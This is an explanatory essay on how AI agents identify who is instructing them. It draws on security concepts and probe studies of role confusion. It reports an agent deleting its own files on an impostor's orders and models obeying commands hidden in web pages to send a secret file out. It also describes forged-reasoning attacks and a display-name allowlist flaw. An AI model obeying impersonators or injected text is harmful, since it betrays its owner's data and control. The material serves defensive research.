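# Can language model agents tell who is instructing them from the conversation alone?

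## Who an agent answers to, and what reaches the model

In a language model agent, a model that generates text chooses actions, such as sending email or running commands, and ordinary software carries them out. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues report in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) that early that year a researcher gave a Discord account the display name of an agent's owner, opened a new private chat and told the agent, in an owner's tone, to delete its own files. The agent deleted them.

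Agents like this one are supposed to take orders from some people and not from others, so there has to be a way to identify who is speaking. Ordinary software can do this before the model runs, by checking an account or a cryptographic key. Alternatively, the model can try to work it out from the name, tone and formatting of the text it receives, and from what the writer seems to know. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had no reliable way to tell their owner from a stranger beyond their written instructions and the conversation. Whether a conversation can be enough to identify someone is a question about evidence as much as about AI, and discussing it requires some terms from computer security and language model design.

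### Principals and the harness

An agent's principals are the people and organisations whose instructions it should follow, and AI companies rank them. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of developers (customers who build applications on the models), then those of users. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the corresponding document for Anthropic's Claude models, describes a "principal hierarchy" of Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users.

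Developer, operator and user are positions in a deployment, and whoever types into the application is the user. These terms work well enough for a public chatbot, but when an agent has access to one person's mail, "user" doesn't distinguish that person from a stranger. Shapira and colleagues therefore use the term "owner" for the human who first configures the agent, controls the machine it runs on and can withdraw its permissions. Anyone else who talks to the agent is a non-owner.

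A language model by itself only continues text. The software that feeds it text and carries out the commands in its output is called the harness. The study used OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a model of the owner's choice to chat services, stored memory, a scheduler and tools.

When someone messages an agent on Discord, the platform delivers the text to the harness, along with some details of the account that sent it. The harness combines the message with other context for the model, such as standing instructions, a profile of the owner and the conversation so far. It converts this into tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model takes as input, and the model generates a continuation. If the continuation is a request to use a tool, such as one that fetches web pages, the harness runs the tool, appends the result and calls the model again. This repeats until the model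 ends its turn.

So the model gets one stream. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, stress that instructions, questions, retrieved pages and the model's own earlier reasoning all arrive in the same continuous sequence of tokens. Role tags, which are special markers that the harness adds, divide the sequence into stretches, and each tag names the role of the text it encloses:

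- system, for standing instructions;
- user, for outside input that calls for a reply;
- reasoning, for the model's own working, which it should trust and act on;
- assistant, for the model's replies;
- tool, for outside material that the model should use but never obey.

Roles are also ranked. In OpenAI's scheme, which adds a separate developer role, system messages outrank developer messages, and developer messages outrank user messages. Tool output has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it some. The ranking is a defence against prompt injection, in which a model obeys text from an untrusted source as if a trusted source had written it. This defence works only if the sender can't choose the role tag, and OpenAI specifies that the application always sets the role from outside the model. Ye and colleagues note that an attacker controls the style of the text but not the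 tags, which the provider controls.

### The role a text came through, and the person behind it

A role tag records the route by which a text arrived and carries no information about who wrote it. This is easy to forget because the most common role is called "user", which sounds like a person.

Under OpenAI's definition, the user role holds what end users type, but it also serves as "a catch-all" for any other data the model is supposed to see. A developer may also submit assistant messages that the model never generated. When a developer builds on OpenAI's models, the model cannot know whether there is an end user distinct from the developer. A real user may also paste in somebody else's words. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user copies an article on productivity into a request for a summary, without noticing a line at the end that asks the assistant to forward private data. That line is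 correctly tagged as coming from the user, who did send it, but OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask the user whether the request is really theirs.

Suppose five people share a Discord channel with an agent, and one of them owns the agent. The harness passes on all five people's messages in the user role. Even a model that reads every role tag perfectly can tell only that the messages came from users, not which one came from the owner. Better tags, or better attention to them, would not help, because the tags are already correct.

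Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack doesn't require the model to judge who is instructing it in a channel. According to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, the agent works there under service accounts that an administrator has set up, everyone in the channel can ask for the same things, and what the agent can do "never changes based on who asked". In a direct message, the agent instead uses the individual's own account and connections to other services. The channel rule is simple, but anyone who gets into the channel can use everything the agent can do there, so the check on who may use it happens when somebody admits a member.

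OpenClaw's developers instead describe its security model as that of a personal assistant with one trusted operator, and warn that the software is not a security boundary between hostile users who share one agent. According to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, direct messages from everyone with access share a single session by default, though an owner can give each sender a separate one. When several people use the same session, their messages all reach the model under the same role.

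Ordinary software can also mistake a channel for a person, without a model being involved. *OpenClaw's commands.allowFrom sender authorization accepted conversation identifiers via ctx.From* (OSV, 2026), a notice in a public database of software flaws, describes a list meant to contain the senders who may give the agent commands. The program also accepted a conversation's identifier as a match, so an owner who had listed a channel's identifier could let the people in that channel command the agent.

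### Identifying, authenticating, authorizing

Security engineers distinguish between several things that people conflate in everyday speech. Suppose Maria owns an agent, and it receives a message with a request to delete last year's backups and her name at the bottom.

Identification picks out who the speaker is supposed to be. For example, the name at the bottom of a message points to Maria rather than her colleague Tom. NIST's *Glossary*, the US standards institute's vocabulary for digital identity, calls this a "claimed identity", meaning a declaration that nobody has validated or verified yet.

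Authentication establishes, to a stated level of assurance, that the speaker is who they claim to be. For example, Maria enters a code from her phone and the harness checks it. NIST uses the word for proof of "possession and control" of something already bound to the person's account, so a convincing manner would not qualify.

Authorization decides what an identified speaker may have done: Maria may delete backups, and Tom may only read them.

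Provenance is a checkable record of where an instruction came from and how it was passed on. For example, a log might show that Maria wrote the request in the company's ticket system and that a second agent forwarded it unchanged.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Tom may prove his identity and still have no right to delete anything. In the pasted article example, the user is genuine and entitled to give orders, but provenance fails for one line. An agent that wipes its files for an impostor has failed at authentication, though its rule about what an owner may order could be sound.

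Authentication usually rests on one of three grounds, which NIST lists as something you know, something you have and something you are. A password is something you know, and a fingerprint is something you are. Something you have can be a phone, a security key or a private key used to compute digital signatures, which nobody without the key can produce for a given message. Conversations often contain things that resemble the first and third kinds. A writer may mention a project that supposedly only Maria would know about, or write in Maria's clipped, lower-case style. The strength of such evidence depends on how many other people could produce it.

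### Traits and error rates

A trait-based biometric recognises people automatically by a bodily or behavioural characteristic. NIST includes faces, fingerprints and voices, as well as habits such as typing rhythm and mouse movement. To verify a claimed identity, the system compares a fresh sample with a reference the person supplied earlier, scores how well the two match, and accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold. An agent that trusts a message because it sounds like the agent's owner does something similar with writing style, though usually without a proper stored reference, a score or a deliberately chosen threshold.

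Scores for genuine speakers and impostors overlap, so every threshold makes some mistakes. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts that the verifier accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that it refuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voice verifier scores 100 genuine attempts and 100 impostor attempts on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Score needed to pass | Impostors accepted | Genuine speakers refused |
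|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| 70 | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| 80 | 1 of 100 | 14 of 100 |

At a threshold of 60, the false acceptance rate is 12% and the false rejection rate is 2%. At 80, the system accepts only one of the impostors but rejects the real speaker about one time in seven. At 70, both rates are 5%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate. Researchers like it because it summarizes a system's accuracy in one number. A system can be run at a different threshold, though, and a bank would presumably choose a stricter one.

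An impostor who may try twenty times, each with an independent 5% chance of success, gets in at least once with a probability of about 64% (one minus 0.95 to the twentieth power). The 5% rate depends on who the impostors were. If the hundred impostors in the table were strangers speaking in their own voices, the figures measure how often two people happen to sound alike, and are of very little use in predicting whether the verifier would accept an attacker who plays a recording of the right person. Such an attack is called spoofing, which means presenting a copied or forged trait to pass as someone else. A verifier's false acceptance rate can be far higher against spoofing than against strangers.

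### What the sender can write

A flaw in OpenClaw shows why it matters whether senders can change the identifier used to check who they are. The program lets an owner list the people who may use the agent. According to an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), versions before a 2026 release checked Discord senders against this list by display name, which account holders can change, instead of by their fixed user ID. Anyone with a Discord account could gain access by taking a listed name. A later notice, OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), records the same weakness for Slack.

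Software made those decisions without a language model. It compared two strings and correctly found that they matched, but it admitted the wrong person because the impostor had written one of them. A better comparison, whether by a program or a model, would have made no difference.

In-conversation cues are anything a sender can write that suggests who is speaking, such as tone, formatting, a stated name, or a show of inside knowledge. A display name is also a cue because the sender chooses it, even though the platform delivers it, often in a separate field. A user ID that the platform inserts where the sender can't write is not an in-conversation cue. Shapira and colleagues write that "displayed identity should not be conflated with verified authority."

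Both kinds of item may reach the model as text. According to *Identity Gate* (Hermes, 2026), a proposal on the issue tracker of another agent project, OpenClaw at that time put the type of chat and the name of the chat service in the system prompt, as metadata for the model to trust. It put the sender's ID just before the message under the label "untrusted", along with the sender's chosen names and any quoted messages. If so, the ID, which the sender could not have written, had the same label as several items that the sender could have written. A sender can also type a line that looks just like one from the platform. Only the typed line is a cue, because the distinction depends on who was able to put each line there. A model that has only the finished text may or may not keep track of that.

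The harness is better placed than the model to tell who sent a message, because it handles the message before the stream exists. By default, OpenClaw answers an unknown sender's direct message with a pairing code and ignores the sender until the owner approves them. This controls who can start the agent, but a separate setting controls whose words the model then reads. By default, that setting lets through quoted replies and earlier messages in a thread even when their writers are not on the allowlist. A user ID also identifies only an account, which someone other than its owner may be using.

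Shapira and colleagues note that OpenClaw's instructions to the model declare who the owner is, but the model has no way to verify this. Because instructions and data are both tokens to a model, they think such a system cannot reliably authenticate instructions, and they expect prompt injection to persist even with an authentication layer on top. The claim about authentication seems too strong if it covers the harness, which can compare a user ID with a stored one and withhold messages that fail the check. The claim about prompt injection is harder to dispute, because even when the harness has established which account sent a message, the message may contain a paragraph that somebody else wrote.

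## What a cue that anyone can copy is able to prove

Suppose the harness doesn't verify who sent a message, and a model has to decide from the text alone whether Maria asked it to delete last year's backups. The message is clipped and in lower case, like most of Maria's messages. How strongly this suggests that she sent it depends on how often she writes this way and how often someone impersonating her would.

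The argument against relying on such cues has three premises:

1. The verifier decides from the text alone.
2. An impostor can put any text in the place where the principal's text would go.
3. An impostor can learn how the principal writes.

If all the premises hold, an impostor can send the same message Maria would have sent. A more capable verifier wouldn't help, because the messages would be identical. But the premises aren't equally secure. Whoever sets up the agent determines whether it relies on text alone and who can write to it, while impostors vary in how well they know Maria's writing. The conclusion holds only to the extent that they know it.

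### The likelihood ratio

A cue's likelihood ratio is the probability that the principal would show it, divided by the probability that an impostor would. Maurer (2000), in *Authentication theory and hypothesis testing*, treated message authentication as a statistical test that makes this kind of comparison, and derived lower bounds on an opponent's chance of cheating successfully when the sender and receiver share a secret key. The same reasoning applies to a writing habit. Observing the habit multiplies the odds that the request is genuine by the habit's likelihood ratio.

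As an invented example, suppose half of all high-stakes requests are genuine, owners show the cue 95% of the time, and strangers writing in their own way show it 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 19, so even odds become 19 to 1, and a request with the cue is 95% likely to be genuine. Now suppose the impostors read some of the owners' old messages and reproduce the cue 95% of the time. The ratio falls to 1, so seeing the cue leaves the probability at 50%. The verifier may have no way of noticing that the impostors have changed how they write.

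The ratio can even drop below 1. Maria sometimes writes in full sentences, perhaps because she is dictating, while a careful impostor imitates her usual style every time. If impostors show the cue in all their messages and Maria shows it in 95% of hers, sounding like Maria makes a message very slightly more likely to be fake.

The result also depends on how many impostors there are. In the table below, an impostor who copies the cue shows it 95% of the time, and one who doesn't shows it 5% of the time. Each entry is the probability that a request with the cue is genuine.

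| Genuine share of requests | No impostors copy | Half of them copy | All of them copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 94% | 90% |
| 50% | 95% | 66% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% | 17% | 10% |

When 99% of requests are genuine, an agent that trusts the cue will nearly always be right, even if every impostor copies it. This is almost entirely because impostors are rare, and the agent would do about as well by trusting everybody. Its owner could easily mistake the high accuracy for evidence that the cue works.

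Impostors are probably more common among some kinds of request than others, because an impostor gains little from having an agent reformat a table and possibly a lot from having it send a payment. Suppose ten of the 1,000 requests an agent receives each month, or 1%, come from impostors. If all ten ask for payments, and the owner asks for only ten payments a month, then half of the payment requests are fake. Copying somebody's style also takes about the same effort whatever the request, so it is most worthwhile for the requests that gain the impostor the most. This is an inference from incentives, and some impostors, such as pranksters, won't follow them. Still, it suggests that a ratio measured on everyday messages will be too high for the requests where a mistake would do the most harm.

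Using more cues helps little against someone who can copy them all. Three independent cues, each with a ratio of 19, would have a combined ratio of 6,859, but the cues are independent only among people who aren't trying to sound like Maria. Somebody who has a few hundred of her messages can copy her punctuation, her greetings and the names of her projects together, so the combined ratio falls towards 1 just as a single one does.

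### Traits are identifiers, not secrets

Security writers made much the same point about biometrics long before language models. In "The Uses and Abuses of Biometrics," a 1999 column in *Communications of the ACM*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that "biometrics are unique identifiers, but they are not secrets." He imagined a system that asks people to mail in a photograph of themselves and compares it with one on file. It is hard to make your face look like Alice's, but easy to photograph her when she isn't looking and mail in the picture.

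Schneier concluded that a verifier has to establish both that the sample matches the one on file and that it came from the person at the time of verification. A guard who watches someone press a thumb to a reader can establish both. A verifier at the far end of a network may receive only a digital thumbprint, which an attacker can inject without forging a thumb. Writing style in a chat is open to the same attack, because there is no sensor or guard and a copied sentence is identical to the original. In a later essay, he noted that fooling some systems is as easy as cutting out a signature and pasting it somewhere else.

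A copied trait is also hard to replace. A bank can cancel a stolen card, but Maria can't change her thumbprint if somebody copies it. Her writing style is slightly easier to change, but changing it would remove the agent's basis for recognising her, and the impostor could read the new messages too.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which US federal agencies follow for online services, adopt this distinction. They require whatever a person uses to authenticate to contain or consist of a secret. A biometric trait doesn't qualify by itself, though it can be a second factor alongside a physical device. The authentication volume (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. One is the difference between strangers and spoofers, since a biometric system's false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks."

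### What two parties can establish without a secret

The copying argument has an exact counterpart in cryptography. Maurer (1997), in *Information-Theoretically Secure Secret-Key Agreement by NOT Authenticated Public Discussion*, considered two parties, Alice and Bob, who want to agree on a secret key but start with no information in common. An adversary, Eve, can read and replace everything they send. Maurer proved that no procedure can protect them, because Eve can carry out whatever steps the procedure gives Alice and say that she is Alice. Bob knows nothing that would distinguish the two, so he accepts Eve exactly as often as he would accept Alice.

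This remains true even if Eve can't read any of Alice's messages to Bob, because she doesn't need them. She also needs no more computing power than Alice has, so making a code hard to break doesn't stop her. An agent that first meets its owner in a chat, with nothing arranged in advance, is in Bob's position. Asking more questions, asking cleverer ones or changing their order doesn't help it.

Such an agent could still establish something weaker. *Secure Computation Without Authentication* (Barak, Canetti and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes entity authentication, which establishes who the other party is, from session authentication, which establishes only that the other party is the same one throughout. Two strangers can achieve session authentication by exchanging newly made public keys and signing every later message. Each then knows that nobody has taken over the conversation halfway through.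 Neither knows whether the other party was an impostor from the beginning, and an attacker can hold a separate, consistent conversation with each of them. An agent would therefore know that the person asking for the deletion is the one who started the conversation, but not who that person is. This guarantee depends on the keys, so plain text that merely continues in the same tone doesn't provide it.

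So an agent needs something from outside the conversation to tell who is instructing it. In *A Calculus for Secure Channel Establishment in Open Networks*, Maurer and Schmid describe cryptography as a way of carrying security forward from an initial setup phase to a later time when only insecure channels are available. During setup, a courier might deliver a key, or somebody might register in person with a passport. In their account, cryptography can't create the link between a person and a channel, which has to come from something like the courier or the passport. They state this as an axiom because they saw no way to prove it.

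The setup can use a second channel that the impostor can't alter, even a very narrow one, instead of a secret. Vaudenay's *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings* shows how to authenticate messages over an insecure channel by using another that carries only very short strings, for example of 15 bits. *Tight Bounds for Unconditional Authentication Protocols*, by Naor, Segev and Smith, gives the example of someone who reads a short string from the display of a new DVD player and types it into a computer. If the adversary has unlimited computing power, keeping the chance of a successful forgery below ε takes a string of 2 log₂(1/ε) bits, plus or minus a constant. For a chance of one in a million, that is around 40 bits, or roughly a twelve-digit number. The assurance comes from the physical setting, where the person can see the display and the attacker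 can't change it, rather than from the messages.

### Passwords, memories and codes typed into a chat

People include cues in conversations that seem to prove who they are, and some of these cues work. In each case, it helps to ask what Maria and the agent shared before the conversation started.

Maria and her agent agree on a **password**, a long random phrase that she types before any dangerous request. This defeats the copying argument at first, because an impostor who knows her style still doesn't know the phrase. The assurance comes entirely from the secret they set up beforehand. The conversation only transmits the password, and anyone who can read the conversation can see it. *Authentication over Noisy Channels* (Lai, 2009) describes a trade-off in which a message has to contain enough information about the secret key to convince the receiver, but an eavesdropper can learn whatever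 it reveals. A password reveals the whole secret at once, so anyone who sees it in a shared channel, a log or a screenshot can replay it, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.

Ordinary login systems protect passwords in ways that a chat typically doesn't. Temoshok and colleagues require an encrypted connection to a verifier that has proved its identity, and they require the verifier to store only a scrambled form of the password, so that a thief who copies the database doesn't get the password itself. A model that checks a password needs the correct one in its context in readable form, and anyone who can talk to the model can try to get it to repeat the password. If the harness instead checks the password, removes it from the message and tells the model only that the check succeeded, the model has no password to leak, but the harness is then doing the authentication.

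An agent can try to check who is instructing it by asking about a shared memory, such as which restaurant Maria booked for her team in March. The answer resembles a password, except that nobody chose it to be hard to find. Everyone on the team knows it, and so does anyone with access to her calendar. NIST calls this method knowledge-based authentication and rules it out, because an answer that presumably only one person knows doesn't count as an acceptable secret. Any assurance comes from the earlier shared experience, so an agent without one has even less to go on. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026), some models made up their own quiz for someone claiming to be their developer, but such a quiz can at most show what the person knows.

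Maria has worked with the agent every day for a year, and no outsider has seen more than a fraction of their conversations. This is the hardest case for the copying argument, because a shared private history can sometimes make authentication possible. Maurer also analysed what happens when Alice and Bob start with related information, including information from their earlier dealings. If Eve can use what she knows to imitate Alice's information so well that Bob can't detect the difference using his own, no procedure works. Otherwise, authentication is possible even if Alice and Bob never agreed on a key, provided they have enough independent pieces of such information.

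His example is a satellite that broadcasts random bits, which everyone receives with some errors. To authenticate a message, Alice attaches a stretch of the bits she received, and Bob counts how many differ from his own. Suppose Alice and Bob each get 10% of the bits wrong and Eve gets 20% wrong. On average, 18% of Alice's bits will differ from Bob's, compared with 26% of Eve's. This small difference becomes more useful as Bob compares more bits. If he compares 100 bits and accepts fewer than 22 differences, Eve passes about one time in seven. If he compares 1,000 bits and accepts fewer than 220, she passes about once in 500 attempts, and he rejects Alice even more rarely. But if Eve's reception is as good as Alice's, she passes as often as Alice does, however many bits they use.

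A year of shared work could serve the same purpose as the broadcast, because someone who knows hundreds of details that an outsider would get wrong is probably the person who was there. But in Maurer's scheme Alice never uses the same bits twice, whereas people retell the same stories, and anyone who reads the chat can later reuse each detail that Maria mentions as proof. Maurer also assumes that everybody knows how good Eve's reception is, but an agent doesn't know how much of its history an outsider has read. Somebody who broke into Maria's account yesterday may have all of it in searchable form, and could then answer questions about last spring more accurately than she can. The history is useful as evidence of identity only while it stays secret, and the agent can't tell from the conversation whether it still is.

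**A one-time code.** Maria's phone displays a six-digit code that changes every half minute, and she types it into the chat. An eavesdropper who sees an old code can't use it. Guessing is also unlikely to work, because Temoshok and colleagues allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts before the system disables the device, which gives a guesser about one chance in 10,000. The assurance comes from a secret value that the phone and the verifier have both stored since she registered the device.

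Because a person types the code in by hand, nothing ties it to a particular session, a gap that matters especially for agents. An impostor who persuades Maria to reveal a fresh code, perhaps by posing as the agent, can pass it on while it is still valid. The code also isn't tied to the request. It is evidence that someone who had the phone, or had got the code from someone who did, was present at that moment, but not that this person wrote the paragraph above it.

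Maria signs the text of her request with a private key and pastes the signature into the chat. The agent then runs a tool that checks the signature against her public key. Other people can read the signature without learning how to sign another request as her, whereas a password can be reused by anyone who reads it. The signature arrives in the conversation, but the assurance comes from her private key and from whoever gave the tool the right public key in advance. If the tool accepts a public key that arrives in the same chat, an impostor can supply their own, and the check will succeed without showing that Maria signed the request.

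An impostor can copy a whole signed request and paste it again next month, and the signature will still be valid. The signed text therefore needs something like a date, an addressee and a number that the tool accepts only once. The model also has to get the result of the signature check from the tool, not from a line that the sender typed. If the harness runs the check and blocks the action unless the check succeeds, a faked result can't get the action through.

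### A reason to check is not a proof of identity

Agents should still pay attention to style, because many impostors won't have bothered to copy it. If a message in Maria's name arrives at four in the morning, in flowery prose, and asks for every file she has, something may well be wrong. With the numbers used earlier, an agent that demands a code whenever the usual cue is missing would catch 95% of the impostors who write in their own way, but would also bother Maria on one in twenty of her genuine requests. That tradeoff seems worthwhile, and it needs no new equipment.

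Online services already do something similar. Temoshok and colleagues call it session monitoring and list signals such as typing rhythm, timing, location and device characteristics. When the signals suggest fraud, the service should make the person authenticate again, end the session or alert staff. Monitoring happens after a login and can lead to another one, but a familiar typing rhythm can't replace a login.

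The same one-way rule would suit an agent, which should be able to add a check when the style is unusual but not remove one because the style is familiar. Under this rule, an impostor who copies Maria perfectly raises no alarm but still has to produce the code for anything dangerous. Without the rule, the impostor gets the backups. With the invented figures, 95 out of 100 copying impostors would raise no alarm, so the lack of an alarm is very weak evidence that the person is Maria.

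The difference between keys and cues is partly one of degree, since keys aren't certain either. Maurer points out that an adversary can always guess a key of fixed length with some chance of success, and the likelihood ratio applies to keys as it does to cues. Suppose a secret has 20 random bits, an impostor gets one guess, and Maria types it correctly 95% of the time. The ratio is then about a million. Even if only one request in ten is genuine, a request with the right secret is more than 99.99% likely to come from her.

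The designer of the system chooses the length of the secret, which fixes an impostor's chance of guessing it, however talented or motivated the impostor is. The secret can still leak, but Maria can then cancel it and set up a new one. An impostor's chance of copying a writing habit, however, depends on what they have read and how hard they have tried, which the designer can't choose and usually can't observe. A risk score estimates how current impostors behave, and it can be quite accurate until they have a reason to behave differently. Authentication is supposed to give a level of assurance that holds even when impostors change their behavior.

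How much an agent should do based on a risk score alone depends on what is at stake. NIST suggests that organisations can divide up a service so that less sensitive functions need less assurance. An agent could reasonably reformat a table for anyone who sounds like Maria, as long as the table holds nothing private, but it would need the code before deleting the backups.

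## Measurements inside models: how they register who is speaking

A sender can copy Maria's tone and greetings but not the role tags, which the harness adds. In 2026 several research groups tried to measure whether models use these tags to identify a message's role.

An agent's behavior alone can't show whether it has registered who is instructing it. If an agent obeys a command hidden in a web page, the model may have treated the command as the user's, or it may have correctly registered that the command came from a tool and followed it anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore examined models' internal states and concluded that the first explanation is correct. In what they call role confusion, the model internally treats text as coming from the role it sounds like instead of the role in its tag.

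### How a role probe works

At each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Later layers work from these numbers, so the numbers must contain anything about the token that the model will use. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train separately to predict some property of the text from the hidden states. Most probes are linear, which means they only compute weighted sums of the numbers. Training a linear probe amounts to searching for a direction in the space of hidden states along which the property varies.

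The obvious way to build a probe for roles would be to train it on real conversations, but there tags and style go together. Text in user tags tends to consist of questions and requests, and text in reasoning tags reads like somebody thinking aloud. A probe could score well by learning what a question looks like, and nobody could tell afterwards whether the tag had mattered. Ye and colleagues avoided this as follows:

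1. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text, which don't sound like any role in particular.
2. They made five copies of each passage and wrapped each copy in a different role tag: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool.
3. They ran the copies through the model and recorded the hidden states of the passage, leaving out the tags themselves.
4. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict which tag surrounded a token.
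5. They applied the finished classifier to real conversations, where it gives each token a probability for each role.

The five copies contain the same words, so the classifier can learn only how each tag changes the hidden states of the text inside it. The researchers also padded some sequences so that a passage's position wouldn't reveal its tag. They accepted a probe only if it worked on neutral passages it hadn't seen and identified the roles in ordinary, correctly tagged conversations.

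A token's user score is the probe's estimate of the probability that the token is inside user tags. Its reasoning, system and tool scores are the corresponding estimates for those roles.

### Style against tags

The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, which reasons before it replies. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's replies. When the researchers deleted every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%, even though the probe had learned only the effects of tags and the scores should have collapsed without them. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

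The style of reasoning seems to push the hidden state in the same direction as the reasoning tag, but more strongly. Ye and colleagues compare this to guessing a stranger's profession from how they talk and dress instead of checking their ID. The guess is usually right because dress usually matches profession.

One conversation with one model is weak evidence, so the researchers repeated the test with 200 conversations and four open models. This time they took messages written by real users and put them inside tool tags, where a command hidden in a web page would appear.

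| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the hidden states followed the tags, text inside tool tags would score near zero as user text and near 100% as tool text. Changing the tags had even less effect on the models' own replies, which still scored 85 to 98% as assistant text inside tool tags.

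The tags do affect the scores, though. Users' messages had tool scores of at most about 5% with correct tags, and between 9% and 20% when moved into tool tags. Tags could also change the model's activations along directions that the probe hasn't learned to detect.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for marks of who is speaking in the hidden states of 25 open models. To keep style constant, they placed the same message in the assistant, user or system role. In 13 models, the hidden states for the assistant role, which is the model's own, were clearly distinct from those for the other two roles. Seven of the 13 could also identify which messages were their own. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, assigned a 77% probability to "you" as the writer when the message was in the assistant role, and at most 7% when it was in another role.

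Both studies tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Both models can recognise their own messages, after some reasoning, when only the tag differs, yet text in the style of the model's replies still scores as assistant text inside tool tags. These results are compatible if the models detect the tag but give more weight to style when the two conflict, as they do in an attack. Li and colleagues didn't test cases where the tag and style conflict.

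Their result also mainly concerns a model's own text. Whether a message was in the user or the system role had only a small effect on how a model predicted the next word, typically between 1.2 and 2.9 times the effect of changing one ordinary word earlier in the conversation. An agent needs this distinction to rank system instructions above user messages.

### Claiming a role in plain words

User text has no single style, unlike a model's reasoning, so Ye and colleagues needed another way to vary how much a command resembled it. They wrote 212 templates around one fixed command, which told an agent to send a secret file to an outside server. Some templates stated in plain words where the command came from. Others imitated the chat formats of various models, and 30 were controls with no hint of a role. The researchers hid the templated commands in Wikipedia pages, which gpt-oss-20b fetched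 as tool output while it worked on a summary. The probe scored only the words of the fixed command.

Templates that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total and all of the top 5% by user score. A claim that the text came from the user moved the hidden states of the text next to it in the same direction as a real user tag does. The attacker needed only a few words to make this claim, and nothing in the page supported it.

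The scores also predicted whether the agent sent the file. Across 1,000 attempts, it did so 2% of the time when the command's user score was in the lowest band and 70% when it was in the highest. Templates that name the user might be better attacks for some other reason, so Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that held the declared role constant. They estimated that each ten-point rise in the user score still multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

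All 1,000 attempts used gpt-oss-20b, an unusually easy target. In a separate test with ordinary hidden commands, it followed them 26% of the time, while the other models did so at most 2% of the time. Ye and colleagues don't think the other models were better at telling roles apart. A model can resist a hidden command because its internal state registers the text as tool output, or because the command resembles attacks from its training. The second kind of resistance fails when an attacker finds a new approach. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human testers who could adapt their attacks got past the defences of leading models nearly every time.

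A related experiment kept an argument fixed and varied its style. The researchers gave six OpenAI models harmful requests, along with text that imitated the model's own reasoning and argued for complying. Rewording the text so that it no longer sounded like the model's reasoning cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the text's average reasoning score fell from 79% to 29%. If the models had been responding to the argument's content, both versions should have worked about equally well. According to Ye and colleagues, the leading closed models mostly resisted this attack by June 2026, but apparently by learning to distrust anything that reads like reasoning, including their own. Developers have also used training and formatting to try to make models rely more on the tags.

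A model can confuse who is speaking even without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes a reply that sounds like a user's command and then, in a later turn, treats it as one. An agent that is supposed to wait for its user's permission could therefore mistake its own text for that permission.

### Position as a cue for system text

System messages normally come first, so a model could learn to recognise them by their tag or by their position. To test which cue gpt-oss-20b had learned, Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted the model's usual system prompt, correctly tagged, 100 tokens in. The untagged text at the beginning had a system score close to 100%, which fell almost steadily through the later text, and the real system prompt scored 5%.

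This test covered one model, and its input was unusual because gpt-oss-20b normally has its system prompt at the start. If early text gained authority just by being early, an instruction at the start of a conversation should also tend to beat a later one. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested a similar prediction with 14 open models and about 1.9 million replies, keeping the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and changing only how they reached the model. The first of two conflicting lines won 72 to 95% of the time when they shared a message, but only 23 to 63% when they were in separate messages. An operator's policy at the start of the system message lost most of its conflicts with later lines in every Qwen model, but won 63% and 76% of them in the two gpt-oss models.

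Position therefore matters in all of these models, but being early helps in some and hurts in others. In gpt-oss, the tag matters too. When the policy came last, the two gpt-oss models followed it about 88% of the time as a developer message, compared with 54 to 63% for the same labelled words in a user message. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that high-ranking text loses its role when it comes late. However, the developer role isn't quite the system role, and these figures measure behaviour rather than probe scores.

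In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed an early policy less often when it came from the system message than when it came from a user message. The system message also contained the tool definitions, and Laddha and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of those definitions from the effect of the system role.

The models also differ in how the system channel affects whether they follow an instruction. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu et al., 2026) compared conflicts between a system and a user message with the same conflicts inside a single user message. Three of the eight models, including gpt-oss-20b, followed an instruction more often when it came through the system channel, three followed it less often, and two showed almost no difference. A finding about how gpt-oss-20b treats system text therefore may not apply to an agent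 that runs on Llama.

### Whether the confusion causes the obedience

Ye and colleagues present role confusion as the cause of successful prompt injections, and their experiments establish part of this. Rewording the forged reasoning without changing its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that style itself affects success. But rewording changes many things in the hidden states at once, so the effect may not depend on the quantity the probe measures. To show that it does, someone would have to edit the hidden states directly and leave the text unchanged, which Ye and colleagues didn't do.

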